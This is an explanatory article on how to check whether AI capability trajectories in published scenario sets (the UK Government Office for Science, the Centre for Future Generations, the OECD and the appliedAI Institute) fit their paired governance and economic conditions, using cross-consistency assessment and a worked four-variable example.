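# Checking whether AI capability trajectories fit the governance and economic conditions they are paired with

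## AI scenario sets and what makes a pairing inconsistent

A scenario is a structured description of one way the future could turn out. Planners usually write several from the same list of factors for readers to compare, and the group is called a scenario set. The oil company Shell publishes sets about energy, and climate researchers share a set called the Shared Socio-economic Pathways. More recently, governments and research institutes have written sets about artificial intelligence. An AI scenario pairs a capability trajectory, which is an assumption about how the abilities of the most capable AI systems change over time, with conditions such as regulation, cooperation between states, investment, adoption and employment.

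Checking a scenario set for consistency means looking for scenarios that contradict themselves or could happen only if well-understood causes stopped working. A variable is a factor that can turn out differently, such as investment, and its states are the outcomes the writers allow for it, such as booming or collapsing. A pairing is one state of one variable taken together with one state of another, such as fast capability growth with binding international limits. A combination includes one state for every variable and gives the basic outline of a scenario. An exclusion rule bars a pairing, or a larger group of states, from every scenario in the set.

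Scenario writers need exclusion rules because each added variable multiplies the number of possible combinations. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post recruiting survey participants, has 13 variables with a total of 43 states. If the states are spread as evenly as possible across the variables, there are 5,038,848 combinations. Morphological analysis lists every combination and removes those whose states cannot occur together, mostly in a step called cross-consistency assessment, in which analysts judge whether each pair of states is possible. Another method, cross-impact balance, scores how much each state promotes or hinders every other, and keeps the combinations in which these influences don't push any variable towards a different state.

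### What the published sets contain

The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 for departments that want to test their policies against a common set of futures. The report uses six variables, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It has five scenarios and three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

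Two of the five, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, pair the same capability trajectory with very different conditions. In both, progress slows after 2028, and skilled people stay ahead of AI at open-ended work. Slow Burn scores 3 on access, 4 on security and 1 on adoption. Organisations give AI little autonomy, and defenders contain most of the harm. Open Frontier scores 5 on access but only 2 on security. Its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or change, have nearly caught up with closed ones, and attackers use them widely. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a trajectory, the middle one, but people stay involved in most tasks in the first and are pushed out of them in the second. Only Take-Off has the fastest trajectory. The office left UK policy out of all five so that a department can add its own and see what changes.

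*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios start from nine yes-or-no variables (reduced from an initial list of 25), which allow 512 combinations. One is automated AI R&D, meaning that AI systems do a large part of the research that produces better AI systems. Each source sets its own threshold for this, and the Centre's is agents able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them for it. Other variables include a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, and a race between the US and Chinese governments, each with a project worth more than $10 billion.

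*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, gives four scenarios that cover only AI capability. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the outcomes for 2030 range from roughly the level of late 2025 to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD offers the paper as a baseline for analysing later developments and their impacts. An earlier OECD paper (2024) gives four scenarios for the global governance of AI, built by crossing safety and responsibility with inclusion and access, but does not include capability scenarios. Combining the two sets gives sixteen pairings, and neither paper provides a way to check them for consistency.

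The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, last updated in August 2026, looks 36 months ahead and has three projections: Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace. They differ only in speed of progress. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is a single storyline that forks only towards its end. Its forerunner, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette *What 2026 looks like*, followed one timeline through growing computing power, better algorithms and the incentives of institutions.

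### How capability gets its conditions

A writer can derive the governance and economic conditions from the capability trajectory. The appliedAI Institute does so openly, treating policy, adoption and society's response as consequences of the speed of AI progress. Institutions cope under Plateau, come under significant strain under Continued Pace, and face a possible crisis under Accelerated Pace, where rules are out of date before anyone has put them into practice. A set built this way has few pairings to check, but the derivation itself needs checking. Because it runs only from capability to conditions, it leaves no room for a treaty that slows AI down. By contrast, in the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of computing power used in training. The appliedAI Institute also gives only one institutional outcome for each speed. It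 adds a column of good outcomes under the heading "If done right", but doesn't tie them to any particular speed.

The alternative is to vary the conditions independently of capability. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI advancement with talent development to produce four futures for jobs in 2030. In one, Supercharged Progress, AI breakthroughs are exponential and the workforce is widely ready for them. The main attraction of crossing variables is that it produces futures nobody would have thought of unprompted. It also produces incoherent ones, so this approach needs exclusion rules the most.

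The UK set mostly belongs here. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability drives higher adoption, but says adoption could stay low even with very capable systems if access remains restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Adoption is therefore partly derived from capability in this set, and a user who treated all six variables as independent would misread it.

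A storyline links capability to conditions by explaining how each event causes the next. AI 2027 uses this method throughout, and the Centre for Future Generations used it after choosing its combinations. In Plateau, a scenario in the Centre's *The future of AI*, models run out of good training data, applications fail to transform the economy as promised, investors lose patience, and developers can no longer pay for much larger models. The reader learns why capability and investment are both low, which is an advantage over a grid. The drawback is that a smooth story makes each step look like the only one possible. The Centre's team first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, and wrote a second ending after outside experts suggested that states might act with more restraint and settle into a long standoff. If the team had kept only its first ending, conflict would have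 seemed to follow inevitably from rivalry.

### Four grounds for dropping a pairing

The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that were "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", and notes that many were more than one of these. There are four grounds for discarding a combination, and separating them helps anyone who wants to reuse or criticise a scenario set.

**The pairing contradicts itself by definition if the front-runner is American.** In the Centre's list, a clear front-runner exists when one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The American lead over China is narrow when the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A Chinese front-runner would satisfy both definitions, because an American developer that trails is also less than a year ahead. The contradiction therefore depends on an unstated premise about the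 front-runner's nationality.

**The pairing conflicts with known causes or facts.** Suppose the computing power used to train new models keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year while private funding for new data centres disappears. This is logically possible, but somebody has to pay for the chips, and the Centre itself writes that growth in training runs relies heavily on exponential growth in investment. Its figures are consistent with this, with annual growth starting from a factor of 2.5 in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. The loss of funding conflicts directly with growth in computing power but only indirectly with growth in capability, since better algorithms could raise capability on a flat budget.

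Scenarios are easier to check against historical facts than against causal claims. The IAMC, a consortium of groups that model climate and energy, has a formal vetting rule that fails any scenario whose carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry for past years differ from the historical record by more than 20%. An AI scenario set could use the same rule for, say, the size of the largest training run to date.

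A pairing can be improbable without being inconsistent. The Centre dropped scenarios that paired an arms race with no automated AI R&D, because AI would "likely" not become a national security priority without the gains from that automation. That may be a reasonable bet, but it could be wrong, because governments can spend heavily on a race because of gains they expect rather than gains they already have.

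**The pairing does not interest the user.** The Centre also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. It said it left this scenario out "not because it is unlikely".

A pairing is inconsistent only if it contradicts itself by definition or conflicts with known causes or facts. A pairing excluded as improbable or uninteresting can still happen, and the exclusion rule should state why it was excluded. An editor can restore an uninteresting pairing for a reader with other interests. Restoring a contradictory pairing would require new definitions, and restoring one that conflicts with a known cause would require explaining why that cause no longer operates.

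### Consistent, plausible, probable

The UK Government Office for Science distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Consistency is a weaker property than most of these, because it requires only that the parts of a scenario fit each other and what is already known. A scenario is plausible if informed people judge that the evidence leaves it open. Probability is a number, and most of the scenario writers decline to give one. The Government Office for Science, the Centre for Future Generations, and Hobbs and colleagues all publish their scenarios without likelihoods.

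A consistent scenario can still be very improbable, because each added detail can only lower the probability that all of it comes true, even as it makes the story more convincing. If a scenario fixes nine variables, and each state has an 80% chance given those already fixed, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8^9, or about 13%.

Experts can also consider a scenario plausible without expecting it. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their specialists what level of AI they expected in 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, slower progress and continued progress. The paper keeps all four scenarios because there was not enough evidence to discount any of them.

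The treatment of a plateau in AI capabilities illustrates all three ideas. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, considered it plausible that progress would halt at about the level of that time. The appliedAI Institute gives its Plateau scenario a 5% probability, against 50% for Continued Pace and 45% for Accelerated Pace. It keeps Plateau because the scenario sets a minimum for the impacts people should expect and the measures they should take. The UK set has no plateau, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. None of these writers found a contradiction in a plateau. They differ over how likely it is and what a scenario at the bottom of the range is for, but a reader who saw only the UK set could easily conclude that a plateau is impossible.

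### End states that nothing reaches in time

A scenario can describe a coherent 2030 and still fail because the world could not get there from the present in time. Grids are prone to this fault because they compare outcomes and leave out the order and speed of events. Hobbs and colleagues point out that their capability levels could arrive on different timescales. Progress might be fast until 2027 and then flatten, or it might not reach the highest level for decades.

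Laws give the clearest cases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. In Decentralised Mayhem, one of the two endings of the Centre's Plateau scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By the middle of 2028, the US, the EU and China have passed harmonised laws that ban the open publication of large models. The hacking and the laws are compatible, but the half-year between them is about a sixth of the time the EU alone needed for the AI Act. Emergencies do speed up lawmaking, so the ending may still be consistent, but that depends on three rival powers being able to pass harmonised laws this quickly in an emergency, which the scenario doesn't argue for.

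Whether a pairing is consistent can also depend on how long it lasts. Earlier in the same Centre for Future Generations scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 use far more computing power than their predecessors even though funding for new data centres is becoming scarce, because developers had paid for the data centres and begun building them before the downturn. Training runs can keep growing for a year or so while investment is scarce, but not for five years. A rule that excludes such a pairing therefore needs to specify a period.

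### What the mistakes cost a policy team

Teams use scenarios to stress-test plans by asking whether a policy would still work in each future. A faulty pairing wastes effort on a world that cannot occur and, worse, can give false reassurance. For example, a ministry might plan to retrain displaced workers using payroll taxes, and test the plan in a scenario that pairs rapid, widespread job losses with steady revenue from those taxes. The plan would pass, but only because the pairing is wrong. Under the Accelerated Pace scenario, the appliedAI Institute instead expects revenue from labour to fall faster than governments can adapt. Higher tax rates, for example, could repair the pairing, but the scenario should then include them and the ministry should test them too. The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams across government to start from its five scenarios, so a fault in one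 would affect many departments' tests at once.

If scenario writers wrongly remove a pairing, nobody tests the plan against a future that may come. For example, a ministry that has prepared for mass displacement will have prepared for the wrong problem if very capable AI goes largely unused because of legal and organisational barriers. The UK office mentions that possibility among its limitations, but none of its five scenarios is built on it. Similarly, if every scenario with powerful open-weight models also includes large-scale misuse, a team deciding whether to restrict those models will find that restriction looks wise every time. The writers determined that result when they chose which futures were interesting, before the team had tested anything.

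A faulty pairing left in a scenario set is easier to catch than a sound one removed by mistake. Readers can see the faulty pairing, and sooner or later an economist or a lawyer will object to it. Reviewers can catch a mistaken removal only if the writers publish what they removed and on which ground.

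## Choosing the variables and their states

Vague definitions make a consistency check unreliable, because analysts judge each pairing by the words that describe it. Two analysts who interpret "powerful open-weight models" differently may disagree about a pairing even if they share the same view of how the world works. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes the assessment as a check on the clarity of the concepts as well as on the combinations. He adds that the meaning of a variable may shift while a group works through the pairs, and that the group may then have to review all its earlier judgements.

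### Which factors to include

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, argues that the right variables depend on the scope of the work, and that a factor one actor has to take as given may be something another can change.

When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, for example, it assumed high capability and kept only the three scenarios with the middle or fastest trajectory. That suits a department planning how to deploy advanced AI, but it can no longer test how its plans would fare if progress slowed. The department also reinterpreted the global cooperation variable to cover whether the UK builds or buys its AI, so an exclusion rule written for the original variable would not apply to the new one, even though the name is the same.

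The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose its initial 25 factors because they could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions. It kept the nine that it considered most causally independent of each other. It dropped upstream factors because they matter mainly through their effect on other variables, and downstream factors because they mostly follow from other variables. CFG's tables name 13 of the 16 dropped factors. The upstream ones include a global recession, relief from chip shortages, a public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chips. Only three are downstream: rapid uptake of AI, job loss, and AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence.

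CFG defined job loss as AI raising US unemployment by at least five percentage points. It dropped the variable because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which automated AI R&D partly captures. None of the nine variables covers unemployment, so no exclusion rule can exclude a scenario whose unemployment rate doesn't fit its capability trajectory. Dropping the variable also assumes that job loss largely follows from autonomy, which a labour ministry would want to test, since firms might be slow to use very capable systems.

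Leaving out upstream variables can hide common causes. According to CFG, losing Taiwanese chips would hinder the growth of computing power and make a US-Chinese race more likely. CFG also expects chip shortages to make automated AI R&D less likely. Losing Taiwanese chips could therefore lead to a race without automated AI R&D, a pairing that CFG's rules exclude. An analyst is less likely to think of this possibility if Taiwan isn't among the variables.

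Some factors are hard to classify as upstream or downstream. CFG classifies a sudden take-off, in which AI goes from half-automating AI R&D to superintelligence in under a month, as upstream because it raises the chance that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. But this take-off can only start once AI R&D is heavily automated, so it is also downstream of one of the nine variables.

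The nine variables do not include investment. The UK set has no separate variable for it either, because the Government Office for Science treats capital as one part of distribution and model access. Testing whether fast progress could continue after a collapse in funding therefore requires adding investment to whichever set is used.

### Leaving out the UK government

The forerunner of the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), also leaves out new UK policy. Every scenario therefore assumes that the government does nothing before 2030, which the report concedes is implausible.

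This matters most in the most disruptive scenario, the 2026 set's Transformation Economy, in which AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030. In all its scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumes that neither regulation nor a major redistribution of income, such as a universal basic income, has prevented the events described. A real government would respond to displacement on this scale, but the Office left that response out on purpose, so its absence isn't an error in the pairing. For the same reason, the set isn't evidence that mass displacement and an inactive government can coexist.

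The boundary is hard to keep because other governments do act in these scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allies align on shared safety standards. If the UK is one of those allies, its government has presumably acted too, and a checker has to decide whether British firms follow the standards. A department that adds a policy also has to recheck the conditions around it. Strict licensing, for instance, could reduce adoption and therefore job losses, but the published scores for both are for scenarios without such licensing.

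### How independent the variables should be

The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that the variables should be independent of each other, but its report also lists how each affects the others. For example, higher capability tends to reduce access, security and cooperation, and poor security tends to limit job losses because people give insecure systems less autonomy.

The variables need to be worded so that choosing a state for one doesn't settle another by definition. Some variables must still causally affect others, because otherwise there would be no causal conflicts for a consistency check to find.

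Ritchey doesn't even insist on that. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, one variable was where to build shelters and another was the aim of the policy. Building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Ritchey defends keeping both variables because one came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, and the contradiction showed where the two clashed. This is a good reason when variables record what different parties want, but the AI sets mostly describe events and conditions, where an overlap is more likely to be a drafting mistake.

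Variables that overlap can create false contradictions. In its 2024 report, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 uncertainties into five variables, each with two extreme outcomes. "Open access" meant more open-source models and small developers, but also less investment and lower computing requirements per model. "Higher capability" meant an early form of artificial general intelligence, which the office defines as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. An analyst might rule out combining these two outcomes because such a system seems to need heavy investment, but that would also rule out every future in which a rich company or a state pays for the system and then publishes it.

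The same report defined higher use of AI to include positive public sentiment, so neither end of that scale describes heavy use combined with public hostility. But in one of its five scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses deploy AI across many sectors and face a strong public backlash. Applying its two-ended scales strictly would have ruled this scenario out, but the office treated them as a temporary simplification and put the detail back later.

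The clash in CFG's list between an American front-runner and a narrow American lead over China arises only under the definition of a narrow lead in CFG's table. The text explaining the exclusions describes a narrow lead as at least a year, which an American front-runner always has.

In 2026 the Government Office for Science split some of its bundled variables. It separated labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. Writers can now combine high adoption with low displacement and ask whether the pairing holds. The office also moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access variable to the capability variable, because they relate more directly to capability. This removes one source of false contradictions about open models, but the lowest capability state now includes a cause, because its description begins with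 constraints slowing progress. Nobody can test capability against computing power in this set, because both belong to the same variable. Global cooperation is still a bundle. Its top score combines agreed standards with fairly stable supply chains, so a world with agreed standards and a blockade that cuts off chips has no obvious score.

### How many states each variable gets

The number of combinations is the product of all the variables' numbers of states. Two variables have as many pairings as the product of their numbers of states, and adding these products for every pair of variables gives the total number of pairings. For example, nine two-state variables form 36 pairs with four pairings each, or 144 pairings in total.

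| Variables | Combinations | Pairings to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with two states (UK set, 2024) | 32 | 40 |
| 9 with two states (CFG) | 512 | 144 |
| 6 with five states (UK set, 2026) | 15,625 | 375 |

The number of pairings grows much more slowly than the number of combinations, so analysts start with pairs. If a panel spends two minutes on each pairing, 40 pairings take 80 minutes and 375 take twelve and a half hours. At the same rate, 15,625 combinations would take more than 500 hours.

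According to Convergence Analysis, the limit for reasoning directly about combinations is around four to six variables. It describes a paper on EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield chose five variables with 486 combinations, then tested the law against one variable at a time. Testing them separately kept the work manageable but could miss effects that appear only when two conditions occur together. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables with 47 states in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations but at most 1,024 pairs of states from different variables.

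Extra states help only if each has a definition. In the 2026 report, the Government Office for Science replaced its five two-ended scales with six five-point ones, but its table describes only scores 1 and 5. As a result, only 60 of the 375 possible pairings of scores from different scales have both scores defined. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in an annex, and without definitions for those scores a reader can't tell which is right. The scores are also relative to today. A score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use, so a reader who took it to mean that hardly anyone uses AI would find conflicts that don't exist.

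Two states are easier to define but lose detail. In CFG's set, AI that could make research 2.9 times faster is in the same state as AI that could not speed it up at all, because the threshold is a threefold speedup.

### Making states observable and dating them

A state is observable if people with the same evidence would agree on whether it holds. CFG gives many of its variables numerical thresholds, but some would be hard to apply. For example, its alignment variable requires a known method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer give accurate feedback. It is hard to see what observation would establish whether a method does this.

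Vague definitions can also hide contradictions. CFG specifies how many countries must join its safety agreement, but says only that the agreement restricts models above "a certain" threshold of computing power, risk or capability. The agreement is compatible with rapidly growing training runs if the threshold is far above any planned run, but not if it is below the largest current run. An analyst who assumes a high threshold will accept the pairing, and nobody will notice that a low one would make it impossible.

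Fixed thresholds go out of date as training runs grow. CFG counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training used more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), about twice the 4.6 × 10^26 it assumes for the largest run of 2024. But it also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that runs of 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. An open-weight model could then count as powerful with about a hundredth of the training computation of the largest model. The Government Office for Science instead measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, currently about three months. This measure stays relevant as the leading models improve, although the office notes that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow.

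Variables need dates because conditions change. CFG records whether something has happened but not when, and at least one of its scenarios runs to 2032. Within one scenario, the American lead over China could be narrow in 2027 and several years long by 2031, but a yes-or-no variable can record only one of these. A date is enough for a condition such as a lead, but investment needs a period because spending takes place over time.

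### The running example

The running example has four variables with two states each, which gives 16 combinations and 24 pairings. The assessment date is 31 December 2030. The thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any published set.

| Variable | State | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fast | On the assessment date, the best AI system succeeds at least half the time on software tasks that take an experienced person 2,000 hours, about a working year |
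| Capability | Slow | The best system succeeds less than half the time on those tasks |
| Investment | Booming | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together have at least 50% more capital spending in 2030 than in 2028, after inflation |
| Investment | Contracting | Their combined capital spending is lower in 2030 than in 2028, after inflation |
| Governance | Binding international limits | Throughout 2030, an agreement binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, and bars any training run that uses more computing power than the largest completed before it took effect |
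| Governance | National and voluntary | No such agreement is in force throughout 2030 |
| Open-weight models | Close behind | On the assessment date, the best open-weight model matches or beats the best closed model on sale six months earlier |
| Open-weight models | Far behind | The best open-weight model falls short of that closed model |

The capability threshold extends a measure that the Government Office for Science takes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, the best models completed software tasks that take people about 12 hours with a success rate of around 50%. If that length doubled every seven months, the rate the office gives, it would pass 2,000 hours in mid-2030. Under slow progress, with a doubling every 15 months, it would still reach about 175 hours, or roughly a month of work, by the end of 2030. Evaluators could hardly pay people to spend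 a year on each test task, so they would need finished projects with reliable records of the hours worked. The measure covers only software, so it would be a poor guide to job losses elsewhere.

The two investment states leave out a rise in spending of less than 50% over the two years, so the 16 combinations don't cover every possible future. A third state would cover this case, but it would mean 24 combinations and 30 pairings. The comparison spans two years because a fall in spending takes time to affect training.

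The governance threshold uses CFG's minimum of 20 countries or regions but sets the ceiling that CFG leaves open. The agreement has to cover all of 2030 because one that took effect in December could hardly have slowed that year's training. It limits computing power, not capability, so it doesn't rule out fast progress by definition, since better algorithms might still produce it. For simplicity, EU law counts as national, and treaties that are signed but not yet in force count as voluntary.

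Analysts judge the effect of investment on capability directly because computing power is not one of the four variables. If it were added as a fifth, they would have to reconsider that judgement, since investment would then affect capability largely through computing power. Ritchey warns that if two variables affect each other only through a third, adding a direct constraint between them constrains them twice and can rule out possible combinations.

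The six-month lag for open-weight models is easy to observe because releases have dates, but the size of the capability gap it implies depends on the speed of progress. If task length doubles every seven months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could six months earlier. If it doubles every 15 months, the ratio is only 1.3.

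## Testing pairs one at a time: cross-consistency assessment

In cross-consistency assessment, analysts judge only whether each pair of states can occur together. If two states can't occur together, no combination containing both can occur, so a computer deletes those combinations. Ritchey estimates that a few hundred judgements are enough for a model with 100,000 combinations.

### How the procedure works

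The analysts list the states of every variable along both edges of a matrix, so that each cell represents one pairing of states. The cells form blocks, one for each pair of variables. N variables give N(N − 1)/2 blocks, so the running example has six blocks of four cells each.

The group takes one block at a time and asks whether its two variables constrain each other directly. If they don't, it leaves the block blank. If they do, it asks whether the two states in each cell can exist together. Ritchey illustrates this with a model of how well Swedish rescue services had prepared for accidents involving hazardous materials. One cell paired a full preparedness plan with staff who had only basic training, and this combination was judged impossible.

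Each cell records only whether two states can coexist, not which one influences the other. Analysts can use causal arguments to judge whether they can coexist. For example, investment may speed up capability growth, and capability growth may attract investment. Both arguments concern the same cell, and the group gives it a single mark.

Ritchey marks each pair as possible, possible but on the boundary, or impossible. Only the impossible mark eliminates combinations. The boundary mark covers unlikely or far-fetched pairs, and a group can add its own flags, such as one for pairs that depend on a decision by senior managers. Fritz Zwicky, the astronomer who founded the method, worked by hand and used only two marks, possible and impossible.

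Sometimes a state seems to conflict with every state of another variable. Forbidding all those pairings would remove the state from every scenario, so Ritchey's software requires the group to add a compatible state to that variable, such as "not relevant". Ritchey also advises writing down the reason for each mark immediately, because groups soon forget. A client may ask why a pairing is impossible, or want an example of one the group allowed.

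### Logical, empirical and normative constraints

A logical constraint follows from the meaning of the words. An empirical constraint comes from knowledge of the world. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, for example, Ritchey marked earthquake prevention as impossible, although better building codes can reduce the damage. A normative constraint rules out a pairing because people think it should not exist. The fire chiefs who worked on the Swedish model agreed that a rescue service could own specialised equipment without training anyone to use it, but they ruled this out because the equipment was scarce and expensive.

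Normative constraints suit a group that is designing something. The fire chiefs could exclude a bad arrangement because the rescue services decide how to equip themselves. Someone writing scenarios for 2030 can't exclude a policy for being bad, because a government may adopt it anyway. Ritchey warns against presenting ideological arguments as evidence, which is a risk with AI because many analysts hold strong views on what governments should do.

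The empirical category includes both pairings that conflict with a known cause and pairings that the group considers highly improbable. A reader who sees only the mark can't tell which kind a pairing is.

According to Ritchey, 1% to 10% of the combinations survive in most models. Models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to rule out developments that far ahead with confidence.

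### A defence study that kept 12 of 768 combinations

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used the technique to classify external threats to Norway as part of a 2007 defence study. The four variables were the type of actor and the actor's goal, method and means. They had 4, 4, 8 and 6 states respectively, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of states. The group judged about two-thirds of the pairs inconsistent, which left 12 combinations, or 1.6%. It then merged similar combinations into six classes, including strategic attack, terrorist attack and crime.

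Many of the bans are uncontroversial, such as the one on a lone individual taking military control of part of a country. But the group also ruled out a state taking military control of all of Norway, even though Johansen accepts that states in general can do this. The group found only Russia might have a motive, and concluded that it lacked the capacity. An invasion would need a large build-up of forces, which would give Norway and NATO time to prepare a defence.

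This ban also removed every combination in which the attacker wants to overthrow the government, because the group assumed that this requires controlling the whole territory. The group therefore excluded the most extreme attack in the model on the basis of a single judgement about one country's armed forces. That judgement may have been sound at the time, but military capacity can change within the period a defence plan covers.

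Johansen notes that changing any judgement would change the result, and he recommends testing alternatives. The ban on full military control needs such a test more than most, because part of his case for the method is that ordinary scenario writing tends to miss rare and extreme events. If an exclusion rule for AI depends on what one country or company can currently do, it should name that country or company and date the judgement.

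### Two bans in the running example

The running example has two bans. One forbids pairing fast capability with contracting investment, and the other forbids pairing binding international limits with open-weight models close behind. Each ban removes four of the 16 combinations. One combination contains both forbidden pairings, so the bans together remove seven and leave nine.

| Capability and investment | Binding limits, open models close | Binding limits, open models far | National rules, open models close | National rules, open models far |
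|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, booming | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fast, contracting | Removed by both bans | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Slow, booming | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Slow, contracting | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The investment ban is there because fast progress is expensive. Developers have relied on ever larger training runs to make their models more capable, and CFG notes that the growth of those runs depends heavily on investment.

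The best argument against the ban is that the example measures annual spending, whereas training depends on all the hardware that companies have accumulated. Suppose the four companies spend 100 units in 2028, 95 in 2029 and 90 in 2030. Their investment is contracting by the example's definition, but they still add 185 units' worth of data centres and chips in 2029 and 2030, and newer chips usually do more for the same money. The example also counts only four companies, so spending by governments and other companies could make up for the fall.

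The timing of a fall in spending also matters. If task length doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would pass 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028, and a fall in spending after that would not take the capability away.

These objections are strong enough that a careful group might mark the pairing as a boundary case. The ban would be easier to defend if "contracting investment" were defined as a fall in spending of at least half. Under the current definition, the ban is an empirical judgement, and it could turn out to be wrong if spending fell only modestly.

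Governments that had agreed on a ceiling for training runs would have a reason to ban developers from publishing the weights of the strongest models, because others could otherwise build on those models and get around the ceiling. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough hardware can train the model further. CFG notes that this further training could take a model past the computing power feasible for a single run from scratch.

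However, the agreement in the running example covers only training runs, not publication. A ceiling could even help open-weight models catch up, because open developers would only have to reach the size at which closed developers must stop. The UK government estimates the current gap at about three months, already well within the example's six. The agreement also needs China's signature, and the Government Office for Science describes China as the leader in open-weight systems. China might refuse any terms that stopped its companies publishing their models.

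The open-weight ban is therefore weaker than the investment ban. It rests on a prediction about what negotiators would put into a treaty, and an analyst who thinks governments should restrict open-weight models could easily mistake that preference for a prediction. Adding a ban on publication to the definition of the agreement would make the pairing a logical contradiction, but analysts could then no longer use it to assess what a treaty limited to training runs would do.

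Dropping either ban would leave 12 combinations instead of nine, because three are excluded only by that ban. The other four blocks contain no forbidden pairing, although fast capability with binding limits is borderline because progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms. The nine remaining combinations have equal standing, since the method doesn't show which are more likely.

### An early AI study that averaged its scores

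*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), one of the first applications to advanced AI, kept the matrix but replaced the judgement about each pairing with a calculation. AI researchers and risk specialists rated each state of the 14 variables separately, giving 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. The score for a pairing was the average for its two states. For example, artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive take-off had 0.55, so the pairing scored 0.53.

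An average like this can't show whether two states fit together. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 0.67, cooperation 0.37 and strong governance 0.43, so strong governance averages 0.55 with an arms race and only 0.40 with cooperation. The first pairing scores higher because respondents thought an arms race was more likely than cooperation. Nobody asked them whether strong governance could exist alongside an arms race.

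Kilian and colleagues included a step for removing inconsistent pairings, but the example they give is a state paired with itself. They report 1,120 pairings after this step, but the 47 states they report can form only 1,081 distinct pairs, even counting pairs within the same variable, so some duplicates must have remained. A clustering algorithm then grouped pairings with similar scores, and the researchers developed four futures from the groups. These ranged from a slow, decentralised take-off to a fast one during an arms race.

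The study is useful mainly as history. Its respondents thought advanced general AI was most likely 20 to 40 years away, and its futures reflect expert expectations in 2022. Its scores measure how likely and how serious experts thought each state would be, so they can't support an exclusion rule.

### The 19 combinations the UK removed

The Government Office for Science followed the standard procedure more closely for its original set. It tested each extreme outcome of its five variables against every other, then removed combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13 of the 32. Experts then voted for the ones they found diverse and interesting enough, and five became scenarios.

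Its methodology chapter doesn't list the 19 combinations that were removed, the pairings that were ruled out or the reasons. It also doesn't list the eight combinations that lost the vote, although these had passed the consistency test and a department might still want to use them.

The number of surviving combinations isn't enough to identify the rules either. Four bans leave exactly 13 combinations if they link the five variables in a chain, with each ban sharing a state with the next. Five bans also leave 13 if four of them pair one state with a state of each other variable and the fifth pairs two of those other states. Each pattern also has many versions, depending on which variables and states it uses.

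The office also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario. Most of the experts it consulted thought that managing the risks would require government action, which the scenarios exclude. A world with capable and safe AI, high use and close international cooperation contains no obvious contradiction. Because the list is missing, readers can't tell whether the office considered such a world incoherent, or found it consistent but didn't include it because of the vote.

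Testing only extremes also limits what the 19 removals can show. Ritchey finds that when variables are scales, the impossible pairings cluster where one variable is at its highest and the other at its lowest, with a band of possible pairings in between. A milder version of a combination the office removed might therefore be coherent.

In 2026, the Government Office for Science said that its new set used the same methodology. It describes the reduction from 32 to 13 to five as part of the 2023 work. For the update, it reports changes to the variables and a rewritten evidence base, but no new count of combinations and no new elimination. The contents page of the 2026 report lists three annexes, covering capability trajectories, the variables, and updates since the earlier report. None of their titles suggests a list of rejected combinations. Either the office didn't repeat the elimination or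 it didn't report doing so.

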